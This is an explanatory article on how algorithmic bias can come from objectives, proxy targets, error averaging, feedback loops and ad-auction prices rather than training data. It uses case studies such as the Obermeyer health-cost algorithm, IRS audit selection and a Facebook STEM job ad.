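# Sources of algorithmic bias other than training data: objectives, market prices and users

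## What does it mean for bias to come from outside the training data?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disparity or error in an automated system's results that is wrong by a stated standard. Most such systems now use machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to patterns in past examples, called the training data, and then apply it to new people. Lenders use these models to decide on loans, courts to estimate the risk of reoffending, and online platforms to choose which advertisements each person sees. Faulty training data, which leave out some group or record past prejudice, are the usual explanation for unequal results and often the right one. But even when nothing is wrong with the data, unequal treatment can come from the goal developers choose for the system, competition from other firms in the market around it, the way users respond to it, or the way staff act on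 its output.

### Disparity, bias and the need for a standard

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in how a system treats them or in what they receive, whatever its cause. If an advertisement for an engineering job reaches 40 women for every 60 men, counting is enough to establish the disparity. Calling it bias also requires a standard for what the numbers should have been. The split is biased if the standard is equal numbers, but unbiased if the standard is the make-up of the platform's users and 40 percent of them are women. If the standard is the pool of qualified engineers, the split may even favour women.

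In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define bias as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm, which may be statistical, moral, social or legal. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If the university measures success by first-year grades and uses the predictions for admissions, it may disadvantage minority students who face extra difficulties in that year. Using second-year grades might not have the same effect. If the university uses the same code to decide who gets extra support, those students may benefit, so nobody could tell from the code alone whether the system is biased.

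Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, cite American figures in which women held 7.8 percent of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97 percent in speech and language pathology. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either difference is morally wrong depends on a moral baseline and on how people come to enter the profession. Statistical and moral standards can also conflict. Danks and London imagine developers who accept statistical bias in a health-care allocation model to avoid moral bias, deliberately training the model on data that depart from current statistics so that it does not prolong an unjust status quo.

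The word "bias" still causes confusion. *Five views on the foundations of data science* (2026) calls it perhaps the most useless word in the field, since it covers everything from harmless statistical patterns to racism. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine*, objects to treating bias and unfairness as the same thing. A dataset that matches the population can be unbiased in the statistician's sense and still carry that population's prejudices.

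### A job-ad platform, step by step

A hypothetical example shows where disparities can enter. An engineering firm pays a platform to show a job advertisement to men and women, and the platform has to decide which users will see it.

The owners begin by choosing an objective, the quantity they build the system to maximise or minimise. They want good matches between people and jobs, but they cannot observe a good match when the ad appears, so they maximise clicks instead. Fazelpour and Danks place this translation of a vague aim into a measurable target at the start of the design process and point out that it involves value judgements. If men click on job ads more readily than equally suitable women do, a system that maximises clicks will favour men, and it will do so more reliably the better it predicts clicks.

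Next, engineers fit the model. In the notation of Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, each person has known features X and an unknown outcome Y, and the model supplies an estimate Ŷ = f(X). For the job ad, Y is whether the user clicks, and the training data are past impressions (an impression is one showing of one ad to one user) with a record of what followed. Faults in the data enter here, for instance if the log omits many women. So do choices about fitting. Engineers commonly minimise average error over all examples. If 5 percent of users belong to a minority, then

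average error = 0.95 × (error on the majority) + 0.05 × (error on the minority),

and an improvement for the majority counts nineteen times as much as an equal improvement for the minority. Nobody has recorded anything wrongly.

The next stage is deployment, the period and setting in which the finished system operates on real people. Here a decision rule turns predictions into actions. The simplest rule that Baumann describes is to act only if the prediction Ŷ exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the model can distinguish only men from women, and correctly estimates that 2.2 percent of men and 2.0 percent of women will click. With a threshold of 2.1 percent, every man sees the ad and no woman does, although their click rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Ad platforms generally run an auction instead of applying a fixed threshold, so market prices also affect who sees an ad. If other advertisers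 bid more for women's attention, an ad with a modest budget will reach mostly men. Lambrecht and Tucker gave this explanation for the skewed audience of an ad for science and technology careers.

Once the ad is running, the platform collects responses and adjusts to them. Users who click on ads that fit a stereotype push the system towards it. The platform also gets no responses from people it never showed the ad. Fazelpour and Danks describe the same gap at a university, which has no grades for the applicants it rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. When a system's outputs shape the data or the people it later learns from, they create a feedback loop, of which there are several types.

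People make the final decision. A recruiter at the engineering firm receives the applications, perhaps with a score beside each, and may trust the score for some candidates but ignore it for others. Fazelpour and Danks note that the decision can therefore be biased if either the algorithm or the recruiter is biased, even if the other is not.

### How researchers classify the sources

The idea that bias has several sources predates modern machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories, which Abeba Birhane summarises in her entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, and would include, for example, a recruiter's old prejudice. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. Emergent bias arises in the context of use, such as a skew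 that appears only when users start clicking.

Danks and London divide the sources of bias in learning systems more finely, into five. Training data can deviate from the population or from a moral standard. An algorithm can use information it should ignore, such as a legally protected characteristic, a problem they call focus bias. It can also process data with a statistically biased method, which engineers often choose deliberately to make results more stable. People can deploy the system in a setting it wasn't built for, and users can misread its output. Danks and London concede that the last two could be called user error, but they include them because many of the cases that the public calls algorithmic bias are of this kind.

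That scheme fit online platforms poorly, since their users continuously shape the results. In *Algorithms, Platforms, and Ethnic Bias*, Silva and Kenney (2018) extended it to nine types of bias across five phases: input, algorithmic operations, output, users and feedback. They list bias from consumers and from feedback loops separately from bias in training data, and note that researchers had focused mostly on training data.

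*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows a system from data collection to use and identifies seven sources of harm.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Perfectly measured data reflect an unequal world, and the model reproduces it | Numerical representations of words link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
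| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some group | About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 1 percent from China |
| Measurement bias | A recorded proxy fits the real quantity less well for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, although police patrol minority communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General language tools mistake local rap lyrics in Chicago teenagers' posts for aggression |
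| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Compressing a model does most damage to accuracy on rare kinds of example |
| Evaluation bias | Test data do not match the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use a system for a problem other than the one it solves | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

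Suresh and Guttag warn that the categories overlap, and they decline to give a checklist of remedies. Two invented cases show why the division is useful. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she adds more records of women, and the model improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable for laboratory jobs, but adding more women to his data changes nothing. The first model had too few examples of women, whereas the second learned from ratings that people had assigned, and the new ratings were as prejudiced as the old ones.

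Suresh and Guttag's first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), listed six sources of bias. They later added learning bias, which they credit to Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who had joined a public dispute over how much algorithmic bias comes from data.

### Is bias "a data problem"?

The dispute began in June 2020 with PULSE, a system that turns a low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one. When a user fed it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then working at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, answered that one cannot reduce the harms to dataset bias.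 LeCun replied that he had never said "only". According to The Gradient, an online magazine, he named five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system.

LeCun argued that data are the primary source of bias in modern systems. Some years earlier, engineers had designed by hand the features that a model would consider, and so built their assumptions into it. Deep learning instead feeds raw inputs such as pixels into generic networks. LeCun argued that choosing one type of network over another does not in itself favour one kind of person, so the remaining bias comes mostly from the data. An analysis of part of the dataset behind PULSE, reported by VentureBeat, supported him, as it found far more white women and men than Black women. Later work on face analysis also supports him, since models with better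 data give better results on darker faces, according to Prospect.

This argument removes features and architecture from LeCun's list of five, but not the objective or deployment. His critics focused on the objective. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, suggested that a system trained on the entire American population could still produce whiter or darker faces depending on whether it minimised squared or absolute error. A simple calculation supports the principle, though not the direction he guessed. Suppose a model must give a single skin-tone value for a blurred image that could belong to any of 100 people, 70 with a lightness of 0.9 and 30 with a lightness of 0.3. With the same data, squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.72, while absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.9, which would be the same whatever the minority's skin tone. LeCun's preferred remedy, equalising how often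 each category appears during training, met a similar objection, that this too is an algorithmic choice.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that repairing the data can achieve only so much, because real data are messy and designers cannot foresee every feature that will cause trouble. In Arriagada-Bruneau's account of the argument, developers can fix the data only if they know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and have complete, reliable labels for them, and they seldom have either. Hooker therefore asks designers to examine their own choices, such as how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which differential privacy reduced the influence of under-represented examples and lowered accuracy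 on them.

These experiments show that design can enlarge a gap, but not that design can create one on its own, because the losses fall on groups with few examples in the data, and Suresh and Guttag accept that more even sampling could help. A study by Degelin and colleagues, which Arriagada-Bruneau describes, appears to go further. They found that a system for recommending research grants, built on the language model BERT, still disfavoured Black lead researchers after they had balanced the dataset and removed explicit markers of identity. But BERT had already been trained on a large body of text, which the balancing did not change. LeCun had pointed out in 2020 that anyone who uses a pre-trained model also takes on its biases.

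An AI system can harm one group more than others even when neither its data nor its model is flawed. In a 2020 letter, *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng described a hypothetical system that sets interest rates for payday loans from "purely unbiased data". In California, a lender could charge 459 percent interest on a 14-day loan of $100, and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately. Even if the system treated every borrower alike, it would still hurt Black Americans most, because its owners had chosen to build a system for payday lending.

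LeCun and Gebru were in part answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why one model drew white faces, which the data explain well. Gebru was concerned with why AI systems harm people, and data can't be the whole answer to that, since even LeCun's own list of causes includes others.

### Where the boundary lies

Bias from training data is harder to distinguish from bias from other sources when a system keeps learning after release. For its first month, the job-ad platform runs on a model that engineers fitted to old impressions. They then refit it on the new clicks. Whatever preferences users showed after release are now in the training data, so an inspector who sees only the second dataset will diagnose a data problem. The platform's own selections also shape the new data, which covers only the people who saw the ad. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm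 interaction* (2020) tests this effect by comparing a model's boundary between relevant and irrelevant items before and after repeated rounds of filtering and relearning.

In most cases, a disparity comes from outside the training data if it would arise even if the initial training set, the one developers used before release, were accurate and representative. By this test, user preferences that enter after release are an outside source, even when they later fill the database. Suppose instead that a recording fault had removed women from the first log, and the platform had then shown them fewer ads and collected fewer of their clicks. The source would be the training data, and the feedback would only have prolonged the fault's effect.

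Data are accurate if they correctly record what they are supposed to record. When developers predict health spending as a stand-in for illness, every spending figure may be correct, and the fault lies in the choice of target. When prejudiced managers rate job candidates and developers treat the ratings as a record of ability, the data are inaccurate. However, a critic could relabel the ratings as managers' opinions. The data would then be accurate, and the fault would lie in the choice of target. We therefore have to specify what a dataset is supposed to record before we can judge whether it is accurate.

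Training data are representative if they reflect the people for whom developers intend the system. Danks and London, who admit to a "fine line" here, give the example of a self-driving car that learned only on American roads. The training data are at fault if its developers meant it for the whole world, but the deployment is at fault if they meant it for the United States and someone sent it to Britain, where people drive on the left. A representative sample need not be balanced. If 5 percent of a population belong to a minority, a faithful sample will contain 5 percent from that minority, and a model that minimises average error may serve them badly. The rule places that disparity outside the data, which is awkward because extra examples from the minority might still fix it.

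The rule also differs from everyday usage on historical bias, which arises when a model learns from an accurate record of an unjust past. The resulting disparity comes from the society that produced the record and from the decision to let past outcomes guide future ones. Correcting the record would not remove the disparity, because the record is already accurate. Many people would nevertheless say that the data are biased, and Fazelpour and Danks classify the case under biases in data.

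## How can the choice of goal produce unfairness from accurate data?

Before fitting a model, developers must decide what it should predict and how to count its mistakes. Both decisions are part of the objective, and either can produce a disparity between groups even when the records contain no errors. The model may predict a quantity that tracks the real aim more closely in one group than in another. Or it may predict the right quantity but achieve a low average error by being accurate for a large group and inaccurate for a small one.

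### How a proxy target goes wrong

The job-ad platform maximised clicks because it could not observe good matches. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need help has a similar problem. Nobody records need directly, so the hospital's developers may predict the cost of treatment instead. Cost is then a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of what its owners want to know.

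Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that developers constantly make this substitution, often without noticing. For example, social networks predict clicks, although people click on many things they do not value. A system that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's true condition is rarely recorded. It therefore learns the radiologists' errors as well as their skill, and those errors may be up to 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

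An imperfect proxy can still treat groups equally. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic illness, whoever the patient is. Cost then ranks patients in the same order as their number of illnesses. Now suppose hospitals spend $2,000 per illness on white patients but only $1,600 on Black patients, who get less care for the same conditions. If a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs five.

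More generally, let N be a person's need and let cost be C = k × N, where k is the spending per unit of need in that person's group. A cost threshold of τ is then a need threshold of τ/k, which is higher for groups with a lower k. Even a model that predicted every patient's cost exactly would not remove this difference. Patients in one group would still reach the threshold with four illnesses, while patients in the other would have to have five.

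### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that affected millions of American patients. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

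Outside researchers can seldom look inside a commercial system. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and its objective, together with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They could therefore check the scores against how ill people turned out to be. Their standard was that Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. If R is the score and H is a measure of illness, the test is

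E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

The algorithm failed because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with equal scores. To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the people at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

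When the researchers ran the same test on cost, they found little difference between Black and white patients with similar scores. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5 percent of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggested other barriers, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. Because the same illness led to less spending on Black patients, they concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

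The researchers then trained three models of their own with the same method, changing only the target. None used race as an input. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the remaining third, looking at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
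|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was fairly good at finding the patients the other two were built to identify, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have seen little sign that the choice of goal mattered. Yet the proportion of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

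The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured people across the country and got the same result, so the finding was not peculiar to one hospital's patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with equal scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the existing model but replaced its target, future cost, with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

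Predicting cost is defensible because these programmes exist partly to save money, and by that standard the original scores were almost unbiased. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable and note that the whole industry made it. But they point out that care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and that it increases spending on primary care and similar services. Even an insurer that cared only about savings would therefore have reason to predict avoidable cost, which would have selected more Black patients. Counting illnesses also has a weakness, because only diagnosed conditions are counted. People with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show, so the true gap in illness could be larger than the measured one.

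### Tax audits: which kind of underpayment to look for

The American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not record taxpayers' race, but it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The study examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year.

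The researchers could not observe race either, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Weighting each return by this probability, which tends to underestimate the gap, gave 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a straight line to audit rates against the probability, which tends to overestimate it, gave 1.34 points. The true gap should lie between these figures if two statistical assumptions hold, and North Carolina records of self-reported race supported both. For comparison, the IRS audited 0.54 percent of the population.

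Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers paid through the tax system. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that higher claim rate explained only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

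The IRS selects most of these returns automatically. According to public documents, its main selection programme aims to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to. The IRS could instead look for the largest total underpayment, whether from a mistaken credit claim, hidden income or inflated deductions. Elzayn and colleagues compared the two goals using audits in which examiners check a return almost line by line. The taxpayers are chosen at random, which avoids the selective labels problem.

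The researchers simulated the IRS auditing the same share of EITC claimants as before, 1.45 percent, but ranking them differently. For each goal, they ran one simulation with a model's predictions and another with an "oracle", which ranks returns by the underpayment that the random audits found. No tax agency could use an oracle, but it shows the effect each goal would have if predictions were perfect.

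| How the IRS chooses returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

*Audit rates use the lower of the two estimates of the racial gap.*

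Changing the goal reversed the gap because the groups tended to make different kinds of error. The random audits found a wrongly claimed child or other dependant on 26.6 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16.3 percent of other claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that family structure is one reason, since a person who helps to support an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child, and Black Americans have lower marriage rates. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and Black taxpayers were under-represented in this group. A wrongly claimed child can cost the government no more than the credits are worth, but the loss from hidden income has no such limit. Returns that the oracle chose for total underpayment were short by an average of $22,578, compared with $9,595 for those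 it chose for credit overclaims.

In a 2023 draft, Elzayn and colleagues also attributed the racial gap in audit rates to the choice between catching as many incorrect returns as possible and recovering the most money. In the later version, they tested this by training models to predict whether a return contained an error of at least $100, instead of how large the error was. This change raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the models targeted total underpayment, but lowered it when they targeted credit overclaims, which was the IRS's actual aim. This choice therefore does not explain the gap.

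The focus on credits does not explain the whole gap. Among EITC claimants, the actual gap was 1.96 percentage points, but an oracle selecting for credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08. Prediction errors seem to account for part of the remainder. The simulated model selected about 2.2 percent of Black claimants whom the oracle would have passed over, compared with 0.9 percent of such claimants who were not Black. The IRS checks claimed children against birth records, and the records of children on Black taxpayers' returns are more likely to lack information about the father. This ordinary data fault adds to the effect of the goal.

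The IRS had practical reasons to concentrate on credits. An audit of an EITC claimant with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, while other EITC audits cost about $23. If the IRS pursued total underpayment at the same audit rate, the expensive cases would rise from 3 to 93 percent of its EITC audits, and the cost of those audits would increase almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra underpayment detected would more than cover the added cost, but they accept that the IRS might have to do fewer audits in the short term. The agency also faces pressure over mistaken payments. The improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Still, Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other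 underpayment.

### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. He said it was considering whether to select returns for broader tax problems instead of EITC overclaims. That September, the IRS announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits aimed at the EITC and several other credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was preparing to test two new ways of selecting returns.

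The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reviewed these efforts in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had significantly cut the number of EITC audits and introduced a new scoring model. One of its two pilots uses machine learning to predict whether people are eligible for the credits they claim, so the method is new but the goal is the same. The other checks for problems with the business expenses of people who claim credits, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues proposed.

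Reducing the number of EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap because fewer people are subject to the unequal selection, but it does not by itself make the selection more equal. In May 2025 the IRS had no results to report on this. TIGTA criticised it for setting no measurable goals for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection each year. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, had raised a related concern in *Tax Enforcement*, warning that the IRS might be missing the riskiest returns because it used too few measures of performance. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale, but its figures on income do not show whether the racial gap has changed.

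### Activity scores and employees on leave

In a July 2026 lawsuit, 26 former Meta employees made a similar allegation about a proxy target in the workplace. They accused the company of using AI-powered software that disproportionately picked people with disabilities, or people who had taken medical leave, for mass layoffs. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions for Layoffs* (2026), they say Meta relied on factors such as productivity and AI token usage. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models process, so a token count measures how heavily someone uses AI tools.

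A company that measures employees' contribution by the total tokens they use could disadvantage some of them even if its records are accurate. For example, two employees might each use a million tokens in every month they work. Over six months, one works throughout and uses six million, while the other takes three months of medical leave and uses three million. The second employee then looks half as valuable. Dividing by time worked would correct this example, but it would not help someone whose disability slows their work.

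Nobody has shown that Meta did anything of this kind. The company says the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Within days of the filing, Judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from finalising the 26 terminations, noting that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) explains that workers often do not know how their employers use AI. The plaintiffs had also signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, which could keep any evidence from becoming public. Even if people made the decisions, there could still be a proxy problem, since managers can misread activity totals as easily as software can.

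### Is a bad target just bad data?

The target, or label, is the value that a model learns to predict, and it is usually a column in the training data. Someone who believes that bias is a data problem could therefore say that developers who predict cost have put the wrong column in the dataset. Obermeyer and colleagues come close to this view when they write that developers must change the data they feed the algorithm, "specifically, the labels we give it".

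Nothing appeared to be wrong with the cost records, and more records of the same kind would have made the cost predictions more accurate without closing the gap. The researchers in the hospital experiment trained all three models on data from the same patients, and the results differed because they trained each model to predict something different.

The tax study provides even clearer evidence, because its oracles rank returns by the errors that examiners found, without any training. With the same audit results, ranking by credit overclaims led to more audits of Black claimants and ranking by total underpayment led to fewer, so training data cannot have caused the difference.

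The objection is stronger when the recorded target is a person's judgement, such as a prejudiced manager's rating of a job candidate. Data can also limit how unfairness is fixed, even when they didn't cause it. Obermeyer and colleagues could switch to predicting illness because the hospital had recorded diagnoses. A developer who had only payment totals would first have to collect data on illness.

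### How averaging can sacrifice a small group

Even with the right target, engineers must decide how to add up mistakes. They commonly minimise average error, which gives a small group little weight. Suppose a model must make a yes-or-no decision about 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and the engineers can choose between two rules.

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total errors |
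|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% of 900 = 45 | 30% of 100 = 30 | 75 |
| Rule 2 | 8% of 900 = 72 | 8% of 100 = 8 | 80 |

Minimising total error selects Rule 1, whose error rate is six times as high for group B as for group A. Rule 1 has the lower total error because group B is small. If group B made up more than 12 percent of the population and the error rates stayed the same, Rule 2 would have the lower total.

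The engineers could also reach Rule 2 without any new data. If they counted each error in group B as one and a half errors, Rule 1 would score 45 + 45 = 90 and Rule 2 would score 72 + 12 = 84. Minimising the error rate of the worst-served group would lead to the same choice, since that rate is 30 percent under Rule 1 and 8 percent under Rule 2.

Neither objective is neutral. A defender of Rule 1 can say that it counts every person's error equally and results in five fewer mistakes overall. A defender of Rule 2 can say that it removes 22 errors from a group of 100 and adds 27 among the 900 people in group A, which raises each member's risk by only three percentage points. The choice between the rules should depend partly on how much harm a mistake does, since a few extra missed cancers matter more than a few extra irrelevant film recommendations.

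The conflict in the example comes from requiring one rule for everyone, so it can also disappear if the engineers are able and allowed to use a different rule for each group. Applying Rule 1 to group A and Rule 2 to group B would produce 45 + 8 = 53 errors, fewer than either rule alone.

Compressing a model can create a similar problem after training. Engineers shrink large neural networks to make them run faster or fit on a phone, for instance by deleting the connections that seem to contribute least. Suresh and Guttag, drawing on experiments by Hooker and others, explain that a network with less capacity tends to preserve information about the most common features, and so loses accuracy mainly on rare ones. An overall accuracy score can hide this loss. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 people, 100 of them in group B. If compression left the error rate for group A at 8 percent but raised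 the rate for group B from 8 to 18 percent, total errors would rise from 80 to 90, and overall accuracy would fall only from 92 to 91 percent. Engineers might accept that for a much smaller model, unless they had measured each group separately.

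## How do advertising prices decide who sees an opportunity?

On a job-ad platform, shops and other advertisers outside the job market can outbid an employer for the chance to show ads to women. The employer's ad may then reach mostly men, even though the employer asked for both sexes and no advertiser meant to exclude anyone.

### How an ad auction works

Each time a user opens a page with space for an ad, the platform runs an automatic contest, called an ad auction, among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to choose the winner:

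total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The bid is the most an advertiser will pay for a result such as a click. The estimated action rate, or predicted relevance, is the platform's estimate of how likely this user is to produce that result. The quality score rates the ad's text and pictures. The platform combines these into a total value and shows the ad with the highest one. The winner generally pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which may be well below its bid.

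Many advertisers set a daily budget and let the platform choose a bid for each user, without seeing the individual bids. Platforms also try to spread a budget over the day, so an advertiser with little money may miss the users whom other advertisers value most.

Suppose a careers website bids $0.20 per click, and 0.131 percent of the men who see its ad click on it, compared with 0.167 percent of the women. These figures come from a real campaign, but the rivals' bids below are invented. Suppose also that the platform predicts both rates correctly and that all the ads have equal quality.

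| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Website's bid per click | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Clicks per 1,000 impressions | 1.31 | 1.67 |
| Value of the website's bid per 1,000 impressions | $0.262 | $0.334 |
| Best rival bid per 1,000 impressions | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| Winner | Website | Rival |

The ad reaches only men, although women are more likely to click on it. Economists call this crowding out, because other advertisers outbid the website for a group it wanted to reach. The website would have to bid about $0.24 per click to win the auctions for women.

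Rivals' bids vary between users, so crowding out usually reduces a group's share of the audience without excluding the group. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) simulated ads for entertainment jobs, a field in which men and women each make up half the workforce. When women's clicks cost 10 percent more on average, an advertiser that bid the same for both sexes reached disproportionately more men. The imbalance was greatest when the advertiser's budget was small.

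### A science-careers ad that reached more men

In an earlier study, researchers created simulated users and found that Google showed an ad for a career-coaching service, which promoted high-paying jobs, to simulated men more often than to simulated women. According to *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019), Google suggested that the service might have targeted both sexes equally but been crowded out of auctions to reach women by advertisers willing to pay more. The researchers could not check this because they could not see the other bids.

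Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, compared several explanations by running an ad campaign with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its Facebook ad, which read "Information about STEM careers", ran in 191 countries and always targeted both men and women over 18. The website first bid at most $0.20 per click. In 29 countries, mostly wealthier ones, too few people saw the ad, so the website raised its maximum bid, to at most $0.60.

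Facebook showed the ad 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, so it appeared 28 percent more often to men. Men were shown the ad more often in every age group, and the gap was widest in the middle of the age range.

| Age | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Men's excess | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
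| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The gap between men and women is smaller in impressions than in people reached, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men who saw it.

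### Clicks, culture or price?

Women clicked on the ad more often than men in every age group, so a lack of interest among women does not explain why a system that maximises clicks would show it to men. Women were not scarce on Facebook either. They made up 54 percent of its American users and, on average, liked and commented on more posts than men. Facebook estimated that an advertiser could reach 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

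Another possibility was that Facebook's system had learned from local culture, because past ads and responses in countries where few women have careers might have taught it to show job ads to men. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore compared the gender gap with World Bank figures on women's employment, women's schooling, equality under the law and national income. None was significantly related to the gap. The test was weak, however, because the World Bank had no figures for many countries, and the researchers grouped these with the countries that scored low. The equality index covered only 42 countries.

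The remaining explanation was price. Facebook suggests how much an advertiser should bid to have a good chance of reaching a chosen group, so Lambrecht and Tucker collected its suggestions for each sex and age group in the countries they had targeted. On average, Facebook suggested bidding about 5 cents more for women than for men, although the margin of error puts the difference between roughly 1 and 10 cents. The estimated premium for women was about 13 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at 35 to 44, but only 2 cents at 18 to 24. This largely matches the pattern in impressions, except at ages 45 to 54, where men received 37 percent more impressions although the premium was only about 3 cents.

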